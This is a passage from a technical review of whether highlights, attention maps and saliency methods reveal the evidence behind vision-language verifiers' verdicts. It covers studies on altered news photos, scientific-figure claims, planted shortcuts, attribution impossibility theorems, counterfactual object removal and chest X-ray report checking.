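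In a picture of an apartment complex in Los Angeles, the generator replaced a leasing sign with an Occupy Wall Street banner, but MIC cited Spanish-style arches that were already in the original photograph. This pair is informative even without mixed pictures, because the arches appear in both versions. If the model labels the original consistent and the altered copy inconsistent, the arches alone cannot explain the difference.

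The model can also find the right object but misidentify it. In a photograph of a military ceremony in Burkina Faso, the generator had given the guards Italian rifles, which MIC identified as Russian. A box around the rifles would have matched the edit perfectly without revealing the mistake.

Zeng and colleagues also tested MIC on 100 claims with two conflicting details in the edited picture. Its verdict score was 95.50, but it correctly identified both types of conflict for only 65% of the edited pictures. One conflict is enough to settle the verdict, so restoring a single detail might not change it, as with the shop sign and the number plates. A causal test on such pictures would need to restore each detail separately and then both together.

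## Scientific figures: finding the right evidence and using it

In the photograph from Burkina Faso, the model found the altered rifles but misidentified them. Finding evidence and reading it correctly are different abilities, and scientific figures make it easier to measure them separately. Many figures consist of several lettered panels, so evaluators can check whether a model names the right panel without having to agree on the edges of a box around the evidence.

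### Naming the right panel

*MuSciClaims* (Lal, Kashi and colleagues, 2025) uses claims from papers in *Nature Physics*, the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Cell*. A program collected sentences that cite a single figure, and people kept 505 that the figure clearly supports. Graduate students then rewrote each claim so that the figure contradicts it, for example by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration". Another 505 examples pair a claim with an unrelated figure from the same paper, so the correct verdict is "neutral". The model receives the claim, the figure and its caption.

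A program also extracted the relevant panels, apparently from citations such as "(Figure 2A)" in the original sentence. The human mark therefore comes from the paper's own citation, not an annotator's judgement. Scientists presumably know where their results are, but they may cite only the panel with the main result and not the one with the control experiment. A model that names both panels then gets a lower precision score.

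Lal and colleagues tested four models on the biology claims. The last two columns give the verdict F1 when the model reasoned about the whole figure and when it had to name the relevant panels first.

| Model | Panel precision | Panel recall | Panel F1 | Verdict F1, whole figure | Verdict F1, panels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
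| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| InternVL3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The models found most of the right panels but added many irrelevant ones. Nearly two thirds of the panels GPT-4o mini named were wrong. Naming panels before giving a verdict lowered the verdict scores of the two GPT models, perhaps because they went on to reason about the irrelevant panels they had listed. The other two models' scores did not change.

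On a sample of 101 claims, the models' verdicts improved when the prompt named the relevant panels, and improved further when the models received only those panels instead of the whole figure. Lal and colleagues conclude that better localisation would improve verdicts, though the models still made many mistakes even when given the right panel. Irrelevant panels also can't explain all the errors, because on average the models did better on figures with several panels than on figures with one.

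A correct panel letter doesn't prove that the model used the picture. Captions describe the panels by letter, so a model can often tell from the text alone that panel F shows the cell counts. It can sometimes guess the verdict from the caption too. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a verdict F1 of 0.68 with the figure and caption and 0.58 with only the caption. GPT-4o mini did slightly better without the figure (0.46) than with it (0.42).

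The best models on the full dataset were o3 and o4-mini, both with an F1 of 0.72. Lal and colleagues examined 100 of o3's errors and attributed 27% to missing knowledge of the field, 23% to wrong conclusions from information the model had read correctly, and 23% to data it had missed or misread. In another 17%, the model gave too much weight to either the caption or the figure. Many of these errors could occur even when the model focuses on the right panel.

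### How later models do

*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on MuSciClaims with two possible verdicts instead of three. GPT-4o was right 73.27% of the time, GPT-5.4 75.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 79.41%. These accuracies aren't comparable with the original F1 scores, but the newer models' lead over GPT-4o suggests modest progress.

Zhou and colleagues also measured separately how well a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, finds evidence and how well it uses it. They took 100 examples each of tables, charts and multi-panel figures, and used GPT-5.5 to help write down the evidence each claim required. They then checked how often the model's reasoning contained that evidence. In a second test, they replaced the image with the evidence in words. They repeated both tests after training the model to use tools that read tables, extract data from charts and zoom in on images.

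| Measure | Tables | Charts | Multi-panel figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, original model | 93% | 87% | 69% |
| Evidence found, trained model | 98% | 93% | 79% |
| Correct verdict when given the evidence, original model | 60% | 75% | 46% |
| Correct verdict when given the evidence, trained model | 71% | 84% | 60% |

Multi-panel figures were hardest on both measures. The original model's verdicts on them were no better than chance, even with the evidence already written out. Some of the written evidence may have been incomplete, but the model clearly had trouble with more than finding the evidence.

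Larger models do much better on a related benchmark. *SciClaimEval* (2026) pairs each claim with an original table or figure that supports it and a slightly altered copy that refutes it. Figures were difficult for all 11 models in the original tests, and even the best was well below the human baseline. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later measured accuracy on figures at 85.3% for Claude Fable 5, 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and 77.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was only slightly more accurate on tables, at 87.1%.

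But when Fable 5 judged each version separately, it got both right for only 74.4% of pairs. When it saw the two versions side by side and had to choose which one supports the claim, it was right 97.7% of the time. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), which covers all the teams in a competition on this benchmark, also reports a large gap between systems that used the pairs and systems that judged one version at a time. Models can evidently spot the decisive difference when they compare two versions and still miss its significance when they have only one, which is all a fact-checker usually has.

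Most of the remaining errors in Bao and colleagues' combined system involved swapped labels, for example when two lines in a chart had exchanged names in the legend. They argue that no model could detect such a swap from the image, because the altered chart is consistent with itself. This seems too strong, because a verifier only has to check the claim against the chart it has, not detect tampering. If the swap makes the claim false, matching each line to its name in the legend is enough to refute the claim. Their system got 88.9% of the pairs with swapped legends right, whereas guessing which version supports the claim would have given 50%.

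### Choosing which figure to check

These benchmarks supply both the claim and the figure or table, but someone reviewing a whole manuscript first has to decide what to check. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 31 manuscripts in which peer reviewers had found a figure or table that contradicted the text. In one manuscript, the caption says the third of three setups takes text as input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it.

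Zhang and colleagues divide the job into three steps:

1. choose a figure that is worth checking;
2. connect something in it, such as an arrow, to the passage that makes a claim about it;
3. decide whether the two agree.

A model may manage the last two steps when someone points to the figure, but never reach them on its own. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review the manuscripts, without telling them that anything was wrong. Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but two grader models accepted only 3.3% as identifying the contradiction. The reviews mentioned the flawed figure about as often as a nearby figure of the same kind with no known flaw (57.9% against 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). A score that counted mentions as matches with the human reviewer would therefore be fairly high even if the models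 had checked nothing.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions and collected 186 reviews for each version:

| Instructions | Reviews accepted as identifying the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Review the paper | 4.3% |
| Review it and check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| Review it, with the flawed figure named but not described as flawed | 20.4% |
| Name the figure and ask for a check | 17.2% |
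| Choose the most central figures, then check the top three | 4.8% |

Asking the models for a check had no clear effect, but telling them which figure to check did. The models usually could not identify that figure themselves, since their top three figures included the flawed one only 34% of the time. The figures most central to a paper's argument are not necessarily the ones with mistakes. Choosing figures by how likely they are to contradict the text might work better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

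Even with the figure named, about four in five reviews missed the contradiction, but the share that discussed the right part of the figure and described the wrong conflict rose from 9.8% to 41.8%. Drawing a border around the flawed figure did not clearly help either, since it didn't show which arrow or bar to compare with which sentence.

In 20 of the manuscripts, the evidence for the contradiction existed only in the drawing, such as the path of an arrow or the height of a bar. Models that received only the paper's text identified none of these contradictions in 120 reviews. They identified 1.7% when given the full pages, and 15.8% when the figure was also named. In the other 11 manuscripts, where the text also contained the evidence, the rates under the same three conditions were 6.1%, 9.1% and 28.8%. The models needed the drawing to find any of the contradictions in the first 20 manuscripts,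 but this doesn't prove that naming the figure made them look at it more carefully. Zhang and colleagues say that to test this, they would have to name the figure to a model that has only the text.

The true success rates are probably lower than reported. Two of the researchers checked a sample from the 1,445 reviews, and both agreed with the graders on only 10 of 19 accepted diagnoses. The comparisons between instructions are still useful if the graders were about equally lenient for each set of instructions.

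### Attention on the evidence when the answer is wrong

A model's written review may not show where its processing went wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, looked at attention weights inside VLMs instead. The models answered questions about images from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. Liu and colleagues counted an image patch as evidence if it overlapped a box. For each layer, they compared average attention on evidence patches with average attention on other patches, separately for right and wrong answers.

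The early layers attended mostly to the words of the question. Deeper layers attended more to the image and concentrated on the evidence, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the image but added the words "nano receiver", which weren't there. Liu and colleagues think it added them because they often appear near "Logitech" in its training data.

These results are averages, so they don't show how often the model attended to the evidence when its answer was wrong. Very strong attention to the evidence in some images could raise the average even if the model didn't attend to it in others.

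Liu and colleagues also measured how well each layer's attention separated evidence patches from other patches, using AUC multiplied by 100, where 50 is chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average was 80.1 over all 28 layers and 89.1 over the best three. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 65.4 over all layers and 80.3 over the best four. The best layers are those whose attention agreed most with the human boxes, which may not be the layers that most affected the answer.

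The researchers then used the attention from these layers to highlight the image. After smoothing the attention map, they darkened the areas with little attention:

new brightness = (0.5 + 0.5 × attention) × old brightness

Attention was scaled from 0 to 1, so that an area with no attention kept half its brightness and an area with full attention was unchanged. The model then answered the question again using the new image. Across eight models and four datasets, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. The gains ranged from 3.6 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 11.1 for LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

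The highlighted areas were the ones with high attention, whether or not they fell inside the human boxes. For LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, Liu and colleagues used highlights from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting the two models' own attention took too much memory. LLaVA-NeXT's gain, the largest, therefore doesn't show that it had found the evidence itself. The four models that used their own attention gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

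The prompt also changed to instruct the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. Most of the datasets' questions are about text in documents, receipts and photographs, so this instruction could increase exact matches by itself. A more general instruction to focus on the relevant evidence made almost no difference, but the fairest control would be the new prompt with the original image.

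### The shape of the attention map

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, asked whether a tidy attention map is a sign of a correct answer. They tested LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which are small and now old models, on 3,090 questions, mostly about whether an object was present, how many there were, or where things were in relation to each other. They described the shape of each map in two ways:

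- Cluster count: keep the patches that hold the top 30% of the attention, count the connected groups they form, and subtract one. A score of 0 means a single focus.
- Entropy: the sum of −m × log(m) over all patches, where m is a patch's share of the attention. A low value means concentrated attention.

The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for cluster count and −0.012 for entropy, and neither differed reliably from zero. A classifier trained on 11 such features predicted whether an answer was right with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to chance.

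More detailed attention data did contain some information. A larger classifier that used the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached an AUC of 0.725, but sampling ten answers to the same question and measuring how far they agreed reached 0.784.

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, although the shape of the attention map predicts almost nothing about whether the answer is right. The size of the drop is hard to interpret without the usual control, which is to hide an equal number of other patches. Studies of chest X-rays test more directly whether attention tracks causal importance.

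Individual cases show that focused attention and correct answers don't always occur together. In one photograph, a dog with a red collar stands on a surfboard. PaliGemma's attention had a single focus, with entropy among the lowest 15% in the dataset, but the model answered that the dog had no collar. Attention was scattered for 22% of correct answers. These answers were often to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, for which scattered attention is reasonable.

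### How both results can hold

Liu and colleagues measured whether attention was in the right place, while Mann and colleagues measured whether it was concentrated. In the flooded street example, attention focused only on the Italian sign has a cluster count of 0, and so does attention focused only on a patch of dark sky. If the model attends to both the sign and the number plates, the count rises to 1, although the model has found more of the evidence. The correlation of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that the location of attention is unrelated to correctness.

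Even so, the location may not predict much. If attention usually reaches the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, knowing that it did so on a particular image adds little. Suppose a verifier gives 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right. Its attention reaches the evidence for 90% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones:

| Attention | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
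| On the evidence | 63 | 24 | 72% |
| Elsewhere | 7 | 6 | 54% |

A match raises the chance that the verdict is right from 70% to only 72%. In general,

P(right, given a match) = P(match, given right) × P(right) / P(match)

so a match is good news only to the extent that matches are more common among right verdicts than wrong ones. The numbers are invented, since neither study reports these rates.

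The evidence could still be necessary for most of the 63 correct verdicts in the first row, and covering it might make many of them wrong. But in the original images the evidence is always visible and the verifier usually attends to it, so attention can't explain much of the difference between right and wrong verdicts. A companion paper, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), describes attention as "causally necessary, not informationally sufficient". This also fits the gains from highlighting, because darkening the rest of the image could help a model that has located the evidence but gives more weight to other parts of the image or to its own expectations.

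### What a match says about the verdict

MuSciClaims shows most clearly why a match doesn't prove that a verdict is correct. Each supported claim has a rewritten version that the same figure contradicts, and the relevant panel is the same for both. Naming that panel therefore counts as a match for both claims, although they need opposite verdicts. A verifier that always answered "supported" could name every panel correctly and still be wrong about every contradicted claim. GPT-4o came fairly close to this when it answered without reasoning, recognising 93% of the supported claims but only 23% of the contradicted ones.

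A match can still be weak evidence that a verdict is correct. In the eye-tracking study by Chen and colleagues, people looked more at the relevant objects when they answered correctly, and something similar may be true of some models. To find out how strong this evidence is for a particular verifier, a developer would have to compare how often its highlights match the human marks when its verdicts are right and when they are wrong. An average overlap score doesn't show this difference. Without that comparison, a user who sees a highlight on the correct panel knows where to check the claim but has little extra reason to believe the verdict.

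## Saliency maps that look right and do not show the cause

A highlight on the right panel would be more useful to a user if it reliably showed what produced the verdict. Researchers have mostly tested saliency maps for this on ordinary image classifiers, where they can scramble the network or plant a known cause in its training data, then check whether the map reflects the change.

### Scrambling the network

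A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this idea in two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

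Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values at each layer on the way back, which gives sharper maps. These maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they still highlighted most of the digit after the model was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's heatmap, also gave almost the same results when the weights were random.

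When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and kept the positive and negative signs of the pixel scores, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the network's top layers. When they ignored the signs, much of the similarity remained, and a bird was still recognisable in one map after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Someone looking at that map would probably not notice that the network no longer worked.

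Boxes that a model is trained to draw can fail this kind of test completely. Scrambling only the verdict head of HAMMER, the system for detecting altered news photographs, would ruin its verdicts without moving any of the boxes.

### Why an edge detector can pass for an explanation

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps and can coincide with what seems relevant to the network's answer. In the image of the flooded street, it would outline the lettering on the shop sign and so overlap with the human mark, although its output does not depend on the verdict.

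They give two reasons why saliency maps can behave in a similar way. One is that some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value. If the background is black, with a pixel value of zero, the product there is zero whatever the gradient, so the object's shape is visible even when the gradients are random.

The other reason is how convolutional networks process images. Suppose a network has one layer with one random filter, which is applied to each three-by-three square of pixels, and only positive results are kept. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the results around it are positive. On a plain wall, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern changes, so an outline appears in the map even though the filter is untrained.

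### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that saliency methods sometimes fail the sanity check because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so maps for a trained network and an untrained one may both reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but conclude that the sanity check may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

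A developer could build a similar test for a verifier by keeping the photograph and changing the caption. The map should highlight the sign if the caption says "Flooding in Porto" and the cars if the caption says "No cars were caught in the flood". If the map stays the same for both captions, it can't explain both verdicts.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. One common measure of how alike two maps look, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes the term

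(2 × covariance of the maps + C) / (variance of one map + variance of the other + C)

where C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they count as very different and get an almost perfect score. A noisy method can therefore pass without explaining anything. In an occlusion test, by contrast, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods that had done better under randomisation.

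Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them can't either, so the map should give that patch a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry information around the randomised layers. In one such network, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

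This last objection doesn't apply once every weight is random, and guided backpropagation barely changed even then. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies, since a random network may respond to the only object in the picture. The test therefore seems most useful for rejecting a map that stays the same even on images designed to make it change. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because noise also passes.

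### Planting a shortcut

A more direct test is to train a network that must rely on a known cue and check whether the saliency map highlights it. Ensuring that the network has no other cue to use is difficult. Even if every cancer X-ray in a dataset has a watermark, a network could learn to recognise the cancer and ignore the watermark.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by randomly labelling photographs of two similar bird species, so that the birds carried no information about the label. They then altered only the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. Any network that was right more than 95% of the time had to be using the alteration, and 70 of the 100 networks reached this level.

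Nearly all of the saliency should have fallen in the region that the researchers altered, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its saliency there when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. The maps often revealed a watermark when it was present, but they did worse on pictures that the network had labelled negative because the watermark was missing. A verifier that had learned to answer "supported" whenever an image had no watermark would therefore be hard to detect from its highlights, because a missing watermark can't be highlighted.

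Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background as planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and cue.

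They then compared each map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. In the table, 1 is a perfect match, and both types of network receive images with the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
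| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.) The saliency maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag better for the normal network. The sharp edges of the lettering may produce high saliency on their own. All the methods performed poorly when the cue was a blurred background.

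These scores also assume that the user has an image with the tag and knows what to look for. To simulate a user who doesn't, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from reliant and normal networks on images without the cue. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue, but the results for the tag are inconclusive. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, suggests, more hopefully, that some explanations may work for unknown cues. But a user rarely has a normal network for comparison and would have to recognise that something is wrong from one set of maps.

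The stronger evidence is an experiment in which 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps apparently raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier, and the median stayed at 3 when participants were also warned about possible cues. It fell to 2 only when the warning was combined with TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output depends on a user-defined concept. Users can test for a cue this way only if they already suspect it.

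Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a saliency method before relying on it. In the flooded street example, a developer could train a verifier that has to use the sky, then check whether the method highlights the sky. If it doesn't, a highlight on the sign is weak evidence that the real verifier used the sign.

### What attribution scores cannot tell a user

Better maps would not solve every problem, because some questions have no answer in the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

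- Complete: the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baseline.
- Linear: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, the attribution for a feature is the same as if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Suppose a verifier's score for "refuted" depends on how visible the sign and the sky are, from 0 (black) to 1 (as photographed):

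score = 0.10 + s(sign) + 0.40 × sky

The baseline is a black picture. By linearity, each feature can be treated alone, and by completeness, the attribution for the sign must be s(1) − s(0). Three different versions of s give the same attributions:

| How s changes as the sign becomes visible | Attribution, sign | Attribution, sky | Score, sign fully visible | Score, sign faded to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
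| Rises to 0.40 by the halfway point, then stays flat | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rises steadily to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Rises to 0.48 at 0.8, then falls to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The attributions alone don't show whether fading the sign slightly would lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. This is true even when the attribution is zero. If s rose to 0.16 at 0.8 and then fell back to zero, the sign would get no attribution, but fading it to 0.8 would raise the score by 0.16.

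The theorem covers any question about how the output behaves when a feature varies within some range around its actual value. It assumes that the feature can take values across and beyond this range, and that the baseline includes values outside it. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple bends outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Suppose the user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "sensitive to the sign" and "insensitive". For any decision rule that uses only the attributions,

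sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising a sensitive model, and specificity is the worst-case chance of recognising an insensitive one. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

The theorem describes the worst case, which real networks might not reach. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data but were no better than guessing on images. But the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weaker evidence about larger regions such as a whole shop sign.

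The theorem also doesn't cover complete removal. All three versions of the verifier lose 0.40 when the sign is blacked out, as the attribution suggests, but only because the example adds up separate effects. When two parts matter only together, as the sign and the words "in Porto" did earlier, the Shapley value understates the effect of removing either one.

Gradients do answer questions about sufficiently small changes, and for anything larger, the user can query the model directly. For one feature, suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The user wants to know whether changing the feature by up to δ can shift the output by at least ε. Trying n random values in that range, and reporting a change only on seeing one larger than ε, gives no false alarms and a sensitivity of

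1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough to find the change at least 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would require roughly 20,000.

An importance score can describe the model correctly and still mislead a user about the evidence. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, in which X₁ = Y − X₂, Y is what the model has to predict, and X₂ is unrelated to Y. The best model adds the two features to recover Y, so common attribution methods give X₂ importance even though it reveals nothing about Y by itself. The paper suggests lighting and weather as possible examples in images. A verifier might use the darkness of the sky to correct for poor light when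 it reads the sign. A highlight on the sky would then be accurate, but a developer could easily mistake this correction for the dark-sky shortcut.

### Is attention an explanation?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) disputes that attention weights explain a prediction, although they look like a more direct record because the network uses them in its calculation. Jain and Wallace studied text models that read a passage and then take a weighted average over its words. The weights often agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights for the same text that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it harder to present the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

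Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, while a real model learns its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters. So they trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not refute the first.

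Much of this disagreement is about whether an explanation must be the only possible account of a prediction, which attention is not, or need only reflect something the model learned, which attention may do. A fact-checker who looks at highlighted words needs them to include the words that mattered, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether attention meets this need using beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and trained a model that was right over 97% of the time. The articles were the only clue to the label, but they received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average. Because such a network mixes information between neighbouring words, the attention may still have contributed to the predictions, but it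 did not show a reader which words mattered.

Images raise the same problem. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) shows that the output of a single attention layer is a sum with one term per patch. Each term is the attention weight multiplied by a vector computed from the patch's contents, so a patch with a large weight may contribute little if its vector is small. From the second layer on, the terms also no longer correspond to places in the picture, because earlier layers have mixed information between patches.

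The HiT network keeps image patches separate through every layer, so its score for a class is a sum of contributions from individual patches. This makes it somewhat less accurate. The contributions are also not fully independent, because the attention weights for all the patches in a layer must add up to 1, so removing one patch raises the weights of the others.

### Removing objects from the scene

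Given these problems, the obvious alternative is to change the picture and see what happens. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, did this for both models and people with a method called Counterfactual Semantic Saliency. It works as follows:

1. A language model lists the objects in a photograph, and a second program outlines them.
2. An image generator removes one object and fills the gap.
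3. The model under test writes five one-sentence descriptions of the original scene and five of the edited one.
4. Another program turns the descriptions into vectors and compares them.

The importance of the object is

1 − average similarity between the original and edited descriptions

The study used 307 scenes and 1,306 edited versions of them. About ten people described each picture, out of 227 in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. The human data therefore consist of measured effects of the edits, not marks that people drew to justify an answer.

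None of the 19 vision-language models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The models picked the object that mattered most to people in 57% to 65% of scenes, while a separate group of people picked it in 73%. Removing large, central or visually striking objects affected the models more than it affected people, but removing a person affected the models less. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to a pile of trash. None of the 19 models identified the rod as important, and removing a large white bird changed their descriptions more.

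Wen and colleagues then checked whether ordinary saliency maps highlight the objects that mattered to one of the models, the small Qwen3-VL-4B. The rank correlation between an object's map score and the effect of removing the object was −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for a method that combines the two, so objects with higher saliency tended to matter less. The result covers only one model, and each object's score was its highest pixel value for any word of the description, so one stray high value could determine it. Audits of medical VLMs make a similar comparison on chest X-rays.

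A researcher testing a verifier could record the probability it assigns to "refuted" instead of comparing descriptions. People could judge the same edited pictures, which would show whether the sign matters as much to the verifier as to them.

### What intervention can miss

As with the edited news photographs, a verifier may respond to the edit itself, such as an unfamiliar grey patch or the faint traces of an image generator. Wen and colleagues' annotators had to check that the object was gone, but not that the rest of the picture was unchanged.

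The replacement also affects what is being tested. Filling the space with wall tests whether the verdict depends on the sign being there. Putting up a Portuguese sign tests whether it depends on what is written on the sign, and a verifier could pass one test and fail the other.

Even a flawless edit can create a combination of features that would never occur naturally. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, let Y be 1 and X₂ be 0.3, so X₁ is 0.7 and the model correctly outputs 1. If the weather changes X₂ to 0.5, X₁ falls to 0.5 and the output is still 1. But if an editor changes only X₂ to 0.5, X₁ stays at 0.7 and the output becomes 1.2. Replacing a dark sky without relighting the street could similarly change the output of a verifier that corrects for lighting, making it look as if the verifier relied on the weather.

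Researchers also have to decide which parts to test. Wen and colleagues left out backgrounds such as sky and sea, along with anything that covered more than 30% of the image, because removing them tends to produce implausible pictures. These exclusions are sensible, but they would have prevented the method from testing the dark sky over the flooded street.

Removing one object at a time also misses redundant clues, such as the sign and the number plates. Zhou and colleagues note that tests that remove features in order of importance have the same weakness, because whichever of two equivalent clues is removed first appears useless. Testing six removable objects in a scene one at a time takes six edited pictures, while testing every combination takes 63.

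A model may also fill in what is missing. Wen and colleagues found that models could often infer the fishing rod from the rest of the scene, and sometimes described a removed object as if it were still there. If a verifier can reconstruct the shop sign from an Italian menu board next to it, removing the sign won't change the verdict, even though the verifier used the sign when it was visible.

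## Chest X-ray statements: trained boxes and heatmaps against radiologists' marks

The evidence for a statement about the heart or lungs is usually visible in a chest X-ray, and radiologists have marked such evidence in several public datasets. Researchers have used these marks in two ways. Some train a verifier to draw a box along with its verdict. Others take heatmaps from VLMs that weren't trained to mark evidence, then hide parts of the X-ray to see which ones affect the answer.

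### Turning a report into findings with locations

VLMs can draft X-ray reports for emergency rooms where no radiologist is immediately available, but the drafts contain mistakes. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, built a system that checks a draft one finding at a time:

1. A text program converts each sentence into findings in a fixed form. For example, a sentence that rules out engorged blood vessels and reports fluid on the right becomes "no vascular congestion, lung" and "yes pulmonary edema, right lung".
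2. A second program draws boxes around 36 anatomical regions of the X-ray and selects the region that the report names, here the right lung. This box is the indicated location.
3. The verifier receives the X-ray and the finding, but not the location. It outputs a probability that the finding is real and the coordinates of a box.
4. The system compares the verifier's box with the indicated location, so it can catch a real finding that the report puts in the wrong place.

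Mistakes in the first two steps carry over to the later steps. In earlier tests, the text program was about 97% accurate, and the region detector had a precision of 0.896 and a recall of 0.881.

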